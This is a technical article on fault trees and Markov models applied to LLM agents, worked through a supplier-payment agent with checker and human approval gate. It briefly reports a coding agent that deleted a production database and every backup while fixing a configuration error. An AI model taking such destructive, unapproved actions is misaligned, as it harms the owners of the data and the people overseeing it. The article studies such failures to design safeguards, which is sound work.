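# Model-based safety assessment of AI agents: fault trees and Markov models when learned components have no failure rates

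## Fault trees, Markov models and the parts of an AI agent

Model-based safety assessment is a group of methods that use a description of a system's architecture to work out how the system can fail. Engineers describe the components and their connections, give each component a failure annotation that states how its output goes wrong, and run a program that combines the annotations into an analysis of the whole system. The result is usually a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to one harmful outcome, or a Markov model, which describes how the system moves from state to state. Engineers developed these methods for aircraft, cars and ships. An AI agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out, is also made of connected components, so an assessor can try to describe it in the same way.

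### Fault trees

Analysts begin a fault tree with the outcome they want to avoid, called the top event, and work backwards through its causes until they reach component failures that they do not break down further, called basic events. Gates connect each event to its causes. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

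Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis* traces the technique to H. A. Watson, who devised it at Bell Laboratories in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is based on a course that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had given its staff and contractors since 1975. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986 because a calculation early in the Apollo programme had given a very low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back.

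Take a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can carry the full load. The top event is that no coolant flows. It sits above an AND gate with two basic events, A (pump 1 fails) and B (pump 2 fails). If each pump fails with probability 0.01 during a mission and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

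where the last term is the probability of B given that A has happened. If whatever stops pump 1 always stops pump 2 as well, that term is 1 and the answer is 0.01, a hundred times worse. For an OR gate the rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and for small probabilities analysts usually drop the last term, which errs on the safe side.

Both pumps now draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.001 (event S). A natural tree has two events under the top AND gate, "pump 1 delivers nothing" and "pump 2 delivers nothing", each of them an OR gate over the pump's own failure and the loss of power. The top event is then (A or S) and (B or S), which simplifies to (A and B) or S. The simplified form lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that suffice to cause the top event. Here they are {A, B} and {S}. Adding their probabilities gives 0.0001 + 0.001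 = 0.0011, nearly all of it from the power supply. Multiplying the probabilities of the two OR gates without simplifying first would give about 0.00012, roughly a ninth of the right answer, because the same event S is under both gates.

Adding up the cut set probabilities is an approximation. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate as long as the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1, and recommend more exact methods when many events have higher probabilities. Hardware failure probabilities are seldom close to that limit, but a component that fails on one request in five is well above it.

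A fault tree covers one top event and only the causes that the analyst judged realistic. Its logic does not depend on failure probabilities. The cut sets {A, B} and {S} follow from the wiring of the cooling system, however reliable the pumps are.

### Markov models

AND and OR gates do not represent the order in which components fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a working unit, a standby spare, and a switch that brings the spare into service. The system keeps running if the switch fails after the spare has taken over, but if the switch fails first, the system fails when the working unit does. A Markov model can represent this difference. It consists of states (everything working, spare in use, switch failed, system failed) and arrows between them, each with the rate or probability of that move. An arrow can run from a failed state back to a working one to represent repair,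 and a path can loop, which suits an agent that calls a tool, gets an error and tries again. Where neither order nor repair matters, the fault tree and the Markov model give identical answers, and the tree is simpler to solve. The number of states in a Markov model grows exponentially with the number of components.

### Failures per hour and failures per request

A failure rate is one of two kinds of figure that can quantify a basic event. It is the expected number of failures per unit of time, and engineers usually take it from records of many identical parts. With a constant rate λ, the probability of failure within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The rate is constant only if the part does not wear out during the period and early testing has already removed the defective parts.

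The other figure is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component fails on one request drawn from a stated mix of requests. It has no unit of time. The standard hardware example is a relief valve that stays shut when the pressure exceeds the limit at which it should open. Fault trees also include human errors as a probability per act.

A sample of Space Shuttle data in the NASA handbook includes both a failure rate per hour and a failure probability per demand for a single part, a burst disk, which is a seal designed to give way under pressure. For external leakage, the analysts multiplied a rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour by a mission time of 217.5 hours to get a probability of about 0.0055. For failure to burst, they used the same figure, 2.55 × 10⁻⁵, as the probability of failure on one demand. Confusing the two would produce an error of more than a factor of 200.

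The figure is also much less certain than a reader might assume from its three digits. The handbook describes the Shuttle rates as coming from historical data and expert input, and the entry for the burst disk has an error factor of 15. This means the analysts' 90 percent range for the rate ran from about 4 in ten million to about 1 in ten thousand. Reliability engineers have long worked with estimates this uncertain, and it would be unfair to demand more precise estimates for an AI system than analysts had for the Shuttle's parts.

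Like a relief valve, an LLM does not wear out while idle, and if it fails, it does so on a request. The appropriate measure is therefore its probability of failure on demand. This probability applies only to a stated mix of requests, which engineers call the operational profile. The same model may have very different probabilities of failure on a company's tidy internal invoices and on e-mail from strangers.

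### From hand-drawn trees to annotated architectures

Analysts have traditionally drawn fault trees by hand from design documents and conversations with the designers. Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis*, observed that different engineers often produce substantively different trees for the same system and settle on a final version through review and consensus. The trees also become outdated. Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, in *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, point out that the manual analysis is separate from the design, so engineers may discover the effect of a design change only after another lengthy analysis. Teams commonly do the analysis only once or twice in a system's life.

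Each top event needs its own fault tree for each architecture. Manolios, Siu and colleagues calculate in *A Model-Based Framework for Analyzing the Safety of System Architectures* that 30 faults of interest and 5 candidate architectures require 150 trees, and a small change to an architecture can alter many of them a great deal. The developers of an AI agent may add a tool or swap the model in an afternoon, so a hand-drawn tree from last month would probably no longer match the agent.

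Model-based assessment addresses this by tying the safety analysis to the architecture. Engineers maintain one description and regenerate the fault trees whenever it changes. Sun, Fleming and Milich (2021), in *Defining and Reasoning about Model-based Safety Analysis*, reviewed two decades of this work and concluded that consistency between the architecture of the design and that of the safety model is a defining feature of the approach, while automation is not. They also warned that automation can lead to complacency, because the tools take the list of failure modes as given and current practice does not address where that list comes from. Joshi and colleagues had similarly conceded that drawing a tree by hand doubles as a review that catches mistakes. The tools therefore keep the trees consistent with the description, but the trees will omit any failure mode that the engineer left out of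 it.

The main families differ in what the engineer writes down for each component. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) appeared in 1999 and was demonstrated on a car's brake-by-wire system. For each component, the engineer fills in a table listing the ways its output can deviate and the internal malfunctions and input deviations that would cause each one. The entry for "no braking command" at a brake controller might read "controller dead, or pedal signal missing". Component fault trees hold much the same information in graphical form. *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel, 2004) gave every component a small fault tree with input and output ports, so that connecting the ports of neighbouring components produces the tree for the system. Both notations leave out normal behaviour, which keeps them compact but makes it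 hard to express a fault that does harm only under particular operating conditions.

An annotation in the modelling language AltaRica is a small machine with states, events that change the state, and rules that give the output in each state. *Performing Safety Analyses with AADL and AltaRica* (Brunel, Feiler and colleagues, 2017) uses the language to model the flight control of a small drone. A basic function in the model has three states: OK, lost and erroneous. It moves from OK to lost at a rate of 0.001 and from OK to erroneous at half that rate. While OK, it passes on whatever quality of data it receives. The model separates "lost" from "erroneous" because a drone that loses its commands may still come down in an acceptable place, whereas one that follows wrong commands may fly off and crash over a populated area. Because AltaRica describes states and transitions, compilers can turn its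 models into fault trees or Markov models.

The fourth family starts from an existing description of the design. AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, is an industry standard for describing embedded systems, including which software runs on which processor. Its error annex lets engineers add error states, error events and the paths along which errors spread. In *Automatic Generation of Static Fault Trees from AADL Models*, Joshi, Vestal and Binns built a tool that generates fault trees from such a model for a commercial analysis program. Because the model records which processor each process runs on, the tool can trace a processor fault to the process without anyone drawing that path. In their example, the event that a software process stops has a fixed occurrence value of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

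In a different approach, engineers inject faults into an executable formal model of the system's normal behaviour and a program searches all the consequences. Nobody has such a model for an LLM, so the assessor of an agent can use only the families that need just a statement of how a component's output goes wrong. In all of these, the annotation has a place for a number. In AltaRica it is the rate on the event. In the error annex it is the occurrence distribution, which the Software Engineering Institute (2016) lists alongside a property for the exposure period.

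### The parts of an agent

An agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, receives an invoice by e-mail and later pays it from the company's account. This process involves five parts.

The LLM takes in text containing standing instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier steps, and produces either a message or a request to use a tool, such as "transfer 4,200 euros to this account". The tools are functions that fetch information from outside the model or act on the world outside it. One reads the mailbox, another looks up a supplier's record, and a third instructs the bank. Even a transfer tool that works correctly will send money to the wrong account if the request contains the wrong account number.

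Memory is a store outside the LLM for notes, past exchanges and documents. Items from it go into the model's input on later runs, so an error stored on Monday can influence a payment on Friday. The control logic is the ordinary program that connects the other parts. It assembles the model's input, checks the reply's format, runs the tool, feeds the result back for the next step, and ends the run when the task is finished or the run reaches a step limit.

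An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. The company might require one for every transfer above 1,000 euros. An assessor has to treat the gate as two components, the software that holds the transfer back and the person who reviews it, because either can fail while the other works.

Most parts of an agent are familiar to safety engineers. Tools, storage and control logic are software written to a specification, and fault trees have included human error for decades. The LLM, however, is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. An agent may contain other learned components, such as a second LLM that checks the first one's proposals or a trained search model that picks which memories to retrieve.

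A first, crude tree for this agent has the same structure as the one for the two pumps. The top event is that money goes to the wrong account, and below it an AND gate joins two basic events: the LLM proposes a wrong transfer, and the person at the approval gate allows it. If each basic event has a probability of 0.01 and the two are independent, the probability of the top event is again 0.0001. For the pumps, an engineer can defend the 0.01. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that the calculation requires a probability for every basic event, and they rank seven sources for it, from mission records of the component itself, through life tests and suppliers' data, down to standard reliability handbooks.

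Rough numbers would often be enough. They report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 percent of the basic events contributed more than 90 percent of the top event's probability, and that the differences between groups of events were so large that the ranking hardly depended on the precision of the data. But the figures still need to be of about the right order of magnitude, and none of the seven places has an obvious entry for the event "the LLM proposes a wrong transfer". The method needs a number for every basic event, and no data sheet supplies one for an LLM. This leaves open how much of the assessment can go ahead without that number, and what could responsibly replace it.

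## Describing an agent so that a tool can analyse it

The method takes two inputs, an architecture model and failure annotations, and an assessor can write both without knowing any probabilities. Describing an agent still takes considerable work, because code, prompts and permissions each define part of its architecture, and some of it forms only while the agent runs.

Consider a fuller version of the agent that pays a company's suppliers. It has six components:

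- R, the document reader, is a trained model that takes an invoice from the mailbox and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number.
- M, the memory of supplier accounts, returns the account number stored for that supplier, or nothing if it has none.
- P, the planner, is an LLM that writes the proposed transfer. Its prompt contains the instruction to use M's number where there is one and R's number otherwise.
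- C, the checker, is a second LLM. It compares the proposal with M's number, or with R's if M returned nothing, and either passes the proposal or ends the run.
- H, the human approver, receives each proposal that C has passed, together with the original invoice, and allows or refuses it.
- T, the payment tool, holds each proposal until H has allowed it and then instructs the bank.

H and the hold in T together make up the approval gate. The top event is still that money goes to the wrong account.

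### Reading the architecture out of the code

Developers usually build such an agent in a framework, a library that connects model calls and tools. In the widely used framework LangGraph, the developer registers each step by name and adds an edge for each permitted transition. The steps exchange values along these edges and through shared state, a set of named slots that several steps can read and write. The code therefore contains most of an architecture model, which a program can extract.

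*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents extractors for four frameworks and defines a correct extraction as one in which every node corresponds to a step in the workflow, every step appears as a node, and an edge connects two nodes exactly when the workflow permits that transition. The extractors found all the nodes and edges in 27 test cases, although these cases used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks and no code from real projects. The mistakes were in classifying the steps. The LangGraph extractor recognised a human step only if its name contained the word "human", and otherwise classified it as an LLM call. An assessor of the payment agent would have to check by hand that the extractor had classified H as a human step.

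Once the graph is right, a short search can test the approval gate by deleting every human step and looking for a path from the start to the sensitive tool. If a path remains, some route to a payment avoids human approval. Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows as a benchmark, ten of which had no human step, though they conceded that some of those ten did work too harmless to need one.

A graph of steps leaves out components that are not steps, such as prompts and memory. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also extracts these from the source code, along with models, tools and approval policies, for programs in five frameworks. Its graph records which components belong to which agent, where control can pass and where information can flow. If one agent writes to a store and another reads from it, the graph shows an information path through the store, even if no line of code connects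 the two agents. For the payment agent, a path through M connects last month's run to today's. In a sample of 60 real projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 components and 28 connections per project. Of two earlier tools, one recovered medians of 4 components and no connections, and the other 2.5 components and 2 connections.

### What boxes and arrows leave out

Even a complete graph can look sound when the workflow is faulty. The best evidence on how often this happens is in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026). They collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 open-source frameworks and excluded those caused by configuration, the software environment or poor model output. The remaining 783 were workflow bugs, defects in how the steps work together.

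About a quarter of these bugs are visible in the topology, the bare pattern of steps and connections. In one such workflow, an "analyze" step always handed over to a "verify" step, which always handed back. The loop had no exit, so a single run cost $47,000 in model calls, when a run with a proper limit should have cost less than $50.

The other three quarters depend on what the steps and slots do at run time. An example workflow that NVIDIA distributes with its agent toolkit ran several steps in parallel, and each wrote a summary into the same shared slot. A merge rule that appends new entries would have kept all the summaries. The slot had no merge rule, so one summary could overwrite another, or the run could abort. A diagram of the workflow doesn't show whether the slot has a merge rule.

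To catch such bugs, Chen and colleagues built APSIS, an analyser that extracts a labelled graph and checks it before anyone runs the workflow. They define a workflow as

W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ).

V is the set of steps and E is the set of edges. Each edge has a type, such as data, control, conditional branch or tool. Σ is the set of shared slots with their merge rules. κ gives each step a kind, such as agent, router or human, and λ labels behaviour, such as whether an input is mandatory or which role a step has. A separate setting records how the framework schedules the steps. APSIS searches this graph for twelve bug patterns. The pattern for a lost update matches any slot that keeps only the last value and is written by two steps with no path along the edges from either one to the other.

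The researchers tested APSIS on 135 reproducible bugs, pairing each faulty workflow with its repaired version. APSIS flagged 84 percent of the faulty workflows, and 91 percent of its warnings were correct. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. The frameworks' built-in validators caught none of the bugs. Three LLM judges flagged 77 to 88 percent of the faulty workflows, but they also flagged 49 to 67 percent of the repaired ones, while APSIS flagged 8 percent.

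When the researchers restricted APSIS to patterns that use only the topology, it found half of the bugs. Restoring the behavioural patterns added another 46. Half is more than one would expect if only a quarter of bugs are visible in the topology, probably because the test gave credit for any warning on a faulty workflow. A bug with a behavioural cause therefore counted as found if it also triggered a structural pattern.

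The patterns and the test cases come from the same collection of reports, so the figure for new code may be lower than 84 percent. But APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 public repositories, and the maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one of these bugs, a workflow returned its final revision without sending it through the reviewer. The payment agent would have the same bug if P could change a proposal after C had passed it. These figures don't cover the LLM's own errors, which the study excluded.

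An assessor needs the missing labels to choose the gates in the fault tree. Suppose a diagram shows two arrows into T, one from C and one from H. If T waits for both to agree, a wrong transfer gets through only if both fail, so the tree needs an AND gate. If T acts on whichever answer arrives first, one failure is enough, so the tree needs an OR gate. An architecture model therefore has to state which inputs each step waits for, what the step does when one is missing, and how shared slots combine what several steps write.

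### Agents that choose their next step

The piping of a cooling system is fixed, but an LLM chooses its next tool during the run, and no analysis of the code can predict that choice. Wang, Hou and colleagues therefore include every transfer of control that the program permits, whether or not it ever happens. When a step picks its successor at run time, Chen and colleagues likewise list all the possible successors and leave the choice open. If a step can start a sub-workflow whose definition is available in advance, they join both workflows into one graph. If they cannot determine a target, they assume that the connection is unsafe.

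A program can permit much more than its developers intend. Suppose P also has direct access to T for small refunds, and its prompt forbids using that access for invoices. The architecture model must still contain an edge from P to T until the developers remove the access, because an instruction in a prompt makes the call less likely but doesn't block it.

The assessor should also draw arrows from each tool to everything its credential can reach. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent in the editor Cursor that, while trying to fix a configuration error, deleted a company's production database and every backup within seconds. The company recovered the data only from an internal snapshot. The agent's credential allowed the deletion, and no step required a person to confirm it. A diagram of the intended work would have had no arrow from "fix configuration" to "delete database".

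Including every permitted path makes the fault tree larger and adds routes that may never occur. Xavier and colleagues treat all conditional branches as possible and did not measure how many false alarms this causes. For a safety analysis, including too many paths is a safer error than leaving some out, provided the list of paths is complete. It cannot be complete if the agent can load new tools, add other agents or write and run its own code. Xavier and colleagues note that such changes void the earlier guarantees until someone checks the new graph. An assessor who cannot repeat the analysis at every change could instead model the code-running tool as one component that may do anything its permissions allow. This model is crude, but it shows how much depends on those permissions.

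### Four ways for an output to go wrong

With the architecture in place, the assessor annotates each component. Safety engineers commonly sort the ways an output can deviate into four classes: it is missing, it occurs when it should not, it has the wrong value, or it comes at the wrong time. For an agent, the important kind of wrong value is one that is well formed, such as a valid account number that belongs to somebody else, because a format check will let it through. Applied to the payment agent, the classes give entries like these:

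| Component | Omission | Unwanted action | Wrong but well-formed value | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM (P) | Proposes nothing for a valid invoice | Proposes a payment for an e-mail that is not an invoice | Proposes a transfer to another supplier's account | Keeps calling tools until the run reaches its step limit |
| Memory (M) | Returns nothing for a known supplier | Overwrites a record without a request | Returns an outdated account number | Returns the record after P has gone ahead without it |
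| Tool (T) | Reports success but sends nothing | Sends the same transfer twice after a retry | Sends money to an account other than the one in the request | Sends the transfer after the due date |
| Approval gate (H and the hold) | H never receives the request | The hold releases a transfer that H has not allowed | H allows a transfer with a wrong account number | H answers after a time limit has expired |

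The classes of failure differ in how easy they are to notice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between LLM agents working on 100 tasks, including shopping, office work and programming. They dropped, delayed or altered messages, replaced them with old ones, or removed part of their content. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2 percent ended in a failed task. The researchers had complete detection records for 8,335 of the failures, and 20.7 percent of those failures were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble.

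None of the failures caused by missed deadlines or by the loss of messages handing over results were silent. When the researchers altered a message's content, 26.3 percent of the failures were silent, and when they removed part of the content but left the message readable, 76.2 percent were. The last figure needs some care because in some workflows the experiment counted a run as failed if the required evidence was missing, and in the example the researchers describe, the final answer was correct. Even so, missing and late messages tend to be easier to detect than readable but wrong ones, which often go unnoticed.

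Delays can grow as they move through an agent. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a one-second delay in a single model call lengthened a small demonstration by about 1.05 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a system of several agents that write software together, the same delay added a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 13.9. The gap suggests that a few very slow runs account for much of the mean.

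Omission and lateness are relevant even when the top event is a misdirected payment. If M returns nothing, P falls back on the number from the invoice, which may be forged. If the developers have programmed the hold to open after an hour and H has not answered by then, the payment goes out without approval.

### Where the lists of failure modes come from

The four classes help the assessor think of possible failures, and they work better with a record of how agents have actually failed. Sun and colleagues warn that safety tools take the list of failure modes as given, and that warning fully applies here. Several research groups have published taxonomies of agent failures.

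The best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), by Cemri and colleagues. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it from 150 execution traces with expert annotators, who agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and lists 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

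Some of the modes translate directly into annotations. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes "information withholding" as a failure to share critical data with other agents, which is an omission at an agent's output. "Incorrect verification" occurs when C passes a wrong proposal. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. It occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94 percent and 50 percent with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

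MAST labels describe symptoms, but an annotation has to attach to the component where the error started. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the step where the error entered. They labelled 44 of the runs "incorrect verification", and the errors in those runs had five kinds of origin: wrong decisions, invented facts, garbled handoffs, misread observations and defective task descriptions. An assessor who knew only the label would annotate the checker and might miss the other places where errors started. An LLM did the tracing under a written protocol, with no human annotators to compare it against, so the exact counts are less certain than the finding that one label can cover several origins.

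Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, criticise MAST for not linking failures to system components. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issue reports and code changes in 40 repositories and sorted them into 34 types, grouped by where in the architecture they occur. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 percent) and changes in the external software that an agent relies on (21.9 percent). These findings are useful for annotating M, T and the control logic. Of the developers who answered a survey, 83.8 percent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, but some said it lacked failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

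Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) give the largest of these lists, with 65 failure types, in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They also record whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, the stage of the work at which the failure occurred, and the capability involved. By their own mapping, 63 percent of the failures they collected from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Every MAST mode matches at least one of their types, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

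Li and colleagues also found that research papers mostly describe failures of planning and reasoning, while GitHub reports mostly describe failures of execution, tools and interfaces. They caution that this difference may reflect what people observe and report. A developer who sees a crash files a bug report, but a plausible account number that belongs to the wrong supplier produces no error message. An assessor can therefore use taxonomies built from bug reports for tools, memory and control logic, but taxonomies built from execution traces are better for P and C.

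No published list can replace knowledge of the particular system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that act for different parties and keep their own information private. Some MAST modes, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, do not occur among these agents, but new ones do. Annotations of single components also cannot express every failure. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe several service agents that each grant a customer a permitted credit but together exceed the company's cap.

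### Faults and deficiencies

A basic event in a traditional fault tree is a breakdown, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking. If P confuses two suppliers with similar names, nothing in it has broken. The LLM has not changed, and it may well make the same mistake again.

Car makers met this problem when they began to use trained models to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Their standard for it, ISO 21448, deals with "functional insufficiencies". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes these as shortcomings in specification or performance that lead to hazardous behaviour only when particular circumstances, called triggering conditions, activate them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) cites the limited range of a front radar as a performance insufficiency. The radar works as designed but cannot detect a car beyond its range.

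In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller brings this idea into component fault trees. The resulting component fault and deficiency tree has a second kind of basic event, the deficiency, which combines an insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. The gates treat a deficiency like any other cause. Zeller applied the method to a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The two top events were a collision and an unintended stop. The cut sets, which could mix faults and deficiencies, showed where the design lacked a safeguard.

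Zeller lists how to quantify deficiencies as an open problem and also questions whether a single event is always the right form, since showing the weakness and the trigger separately can be clearer. Separating them also has a practical advantage for the payment agent. The weakness, "P confuses suppliers with similar names", is hard to put a number on, but the company can check for the trigger, "M contains two suppliers with similar names", and give those suppliers more distinct names in its records without knowing how reliable P is.

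### What a component does with a wrong input

The other half of an annotation describes what a component does when it works normally but receives a wrong input. It can pass the error on, as T does when it pays a wrong account number it was given. It can mask the error, as P does when R misreads an invoice and P uses the correct number from M. Or it can transform the error into one of a different class, as when a missing record in M leads P to propose a wrong account.

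For ordinary software, engineers can usually read this behaviour from the specification. For an LLM they have to measure it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran groups of agents twice on the same question, once with an error planted in the input. An LLM judge scored from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. It gave separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. For each agent the researchers then fitted a table of weights K such that

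x_out ≈ K · x_in,

where x_in and x_out are the four scores for the agent's input and output. Weights near zero mean that the agent masks an error. A large weight from one kind of error to the same kind means that the agent passes it on, and a large weight between different kinds means that it transforms one into the other. A second set of weights describes how messages from earlier agents combine into the input of the next.

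Yu and colleagues chained these weights along the workflow to predict how strongly the final output would change. They tested the method on six workflows with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the individual agents. The average error in the predicted size of the response was only slightly lower, at 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The method therefore shows fairly well which arrangements are more vulnerable, but not by how much. As Yu and colleagues point out, the scores are not probabilities of failure, so an assessor cannot enter them in a fault tree, but can use them to support or refute a claim that a particular agent masks errors. About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

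The same experiments compared an error in one agent's input with an error in an input that all the agents shared. Averaged over the six workflows, the error in a single agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, and the error in the shared input by 16 to 27. The other agents can often compensate when one agent receives wrong information, but not when they have all received the same wrong information. In the payment agent, M is a shared input of this kind, since it supplies both P and C.

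Failed runs give little reason to expect an LLM to mask errors unaided, so an assessor should assume that it passes them on unless a test shows otherwise. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. The error typically began as a false belief, went to another agent in a message and ended in an action, with a median of five steps on the way.

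The architecture can also mask faults. Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents, one of which sent the collected evidence to the final decision step both through a checker and directly. In that arrangement, 53.0 percent of the tasks with an injected fault still succeeded, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 percent in the other two. Nearly all of the benefit came when the fault hit the handover of evidence an agent had already collected. If the original request never reached that agent, there was no evidence to send by either path.

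The payment agent should not copy this arrangement. A second path from P to T that bypassed C and H would let payments continue when a message went missing, but it would also let wrong account numbers through unchecked. Because a change that masks omissions can let wrong values through, the annotations need to distinguish the two.

### The payment agent's annotations

To analyse the top event, the assessor needs only the deviations that can lead to a payment to the wrong account. The lower-case letters stand for basic events.

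| Component | How its output goes wrong | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| R | Delivers an account number that is not the supplier's | r: R misreads the invoice; or f: the invoice is forged |
| M | Returns a wrong account number | m: the stored record is wrong |
| M | Returns nothing | o: M has no record for the supplier or fails to find it |
| P | Proposes a transfer to a wrong account | p: P writes a wrong number although its inputs are right; or M returns a wrong number; or M returns nothing and R's number is wrong |
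| C | Passes a wrong proposal | c: C overlooks the mismatch; or M returns a wrong number; or M returns nothing and R's number is wrong |
| H | Allows a wrong transfer | h: H does not notice the error |
| T | Sends money to a wrong account | t: T changes the account number; or P's proposal is wrong, C passes it, and either H allows it or g: the hold releases it without H's answer |

Written as a formula, the last row is

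T wrong = t OR (P wrong AND C passes AND (H allows OR g)).

Each row refers only to the component itself and the outputs of its neighbours, so a developer who replaces R has to revise only one row.

The row for C shows that C compares the proposal with the same record that P used, a weakness that a diagram of the agent would not show. If that record is wrong, P copies the wrong number and C finds that everything matches. Of the failures in the table, C protects only against P's own slips, and it is less effective against those if P and C run on the same underlying model and tend to make the same mistakes.

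The table includes two basic events that are not component failures, because a payment can go wrong through them even when R, P and C all do what their developers intended. A forged invoice (f) comes from outside the system, and M has no record (o) whenever a supplier is new, which may be often.

The letter h covers two situations that are very different for the person at the gate. If the stored record is wrong, the invoice on H's screen shows a different number from the proposal, and a careful approver can notice. If the invoice is forged and the supplier is new, the two numbers agree, and H would have to telephone the supplier to discover the forgery. One symbol is enough to work out which combinations of events lead to a wrong payment, but an assessor who wants to assign probabilities will have to treat the two situations separately.

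## Generating the fault tree and reading it without probabilities

With the connections and annotations written down, a program can build the fault tree by repeated substitution. HiP-HOPS, which works from a table of output deviations for each component, follows these steps:

1. Take the harmful deviation at the system's output as the top event.
2. Look up the annotation for that deviation and write its causes underneath, with the gates that the annotation specifies.
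3. Where a cause is a wrong input, follow the connection upstream to the component that supplies it, and substitute that component's annotation.
4. Continue until every branch ends in a basic event.
5. Simplify the resulting expression to its minimal cut sets.

None of these steps uses a probability. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that the structure of a generated tree is easier to understand than that of many hand-drawn trees, which often depend on assumptions the analyst never stated.

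In step 3 the program has to match the class of deviation as well as the connection. An empty reply from M has different consequences from a wrong number, so the two need separate branches. Sometimes an annotation mentions an input deviation that the upstream component has no entry for. In *Proposal for extension of meta-model for error failure and propagation analysis*, a comparison of HiP-HOPS and AltaRica for the car industry, Meurville, Cuenot and colleagues (2013) call this a dangling deviation and note that HiP-HOPS warns the user about it. The payment agent would trigger this warning if P's row mentioned an empty reply from M but M's table had no row for one.

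Step 5 relies mainly on two rules of Boolean algebra:

x AND x = x

x OR (x AND y) = x

The first rule merges duplicate events within a combination. The second discards any combination that contains a smaller sufficient one.

### A payment agent with independent checks

The algorithm is easiest to follow on a simpler design than the fully annotated agent. Suppose that an error from either R or M leads P to propose a wrong transfer. C compares the proposal with a supplier list that the accounts department keeps separately, and H compares it with the signed contract. The hold never opens without H's answer. The annotations are then:

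T wrong = t OR (P wrong AND C passes AND H allows)

P wrong = p OR R wrong OR M wrong

R wrong = r, M wrong = m, C passes = c, H allows = h

The program starts at T. Its annotation has one basic event, t, and three inputs to trace. Substituting P's annotation brings in R and M, and after one more round only basic events remain:

TOP = t OR ((r OR m OR p) AND c AND h)

Multiplying out gives four minimal cut sets: {t}, {r, c, h}, {m, c, h} and {p, c, h}. The payment tool can cause a wrong payment by itself. Each of the other cut sets combines an initial error with the failure of both checks.

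Now suppose the developers drop the separate supplier list and let C look up the account number in M. C still checks every proposal before H sees it, but C now also passes a wrong proposal whenever M is wrong, so its annotation becomes "c OR m". The part of the expression after t changes to:

(r OR m OR p) AND (c OR m) AND h = (m OR (r AND c) OR (p AND c)) AND h

Together, m and h are now enough to cause a wrong payment without c, so {m, c, h} shrinks to {m, h}. C no longer protects against a wrong record, but it still protects against misread invoices and slips by P.

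The developers might then make H's work easier by showing the account number from M on the approval screen instead of the contract. H's annotation becomes "h OR m", and {m, h} shrinks to {m}. One wrong record now sends the money to the wrong account, even though every proposal still passes through two checks.

A shared model has a similar effect. Suppose that P and C in the design with independent checks run on the same LLM, which treats two suppliers with nearly identical names as one. This blind spot, s, makes P propose the wrong account and C accept it. Adding s to both annotations produces the new cut set {s, h}. The analysis shows that the blind spot defeats C, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

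| Design | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| C and H use sources of their own | {t}, {r, c, h}, {m, c, h}, {p, c, h} |
| C uses M | {t}, {m, h}, {r, c, h}, {p, c, h} |
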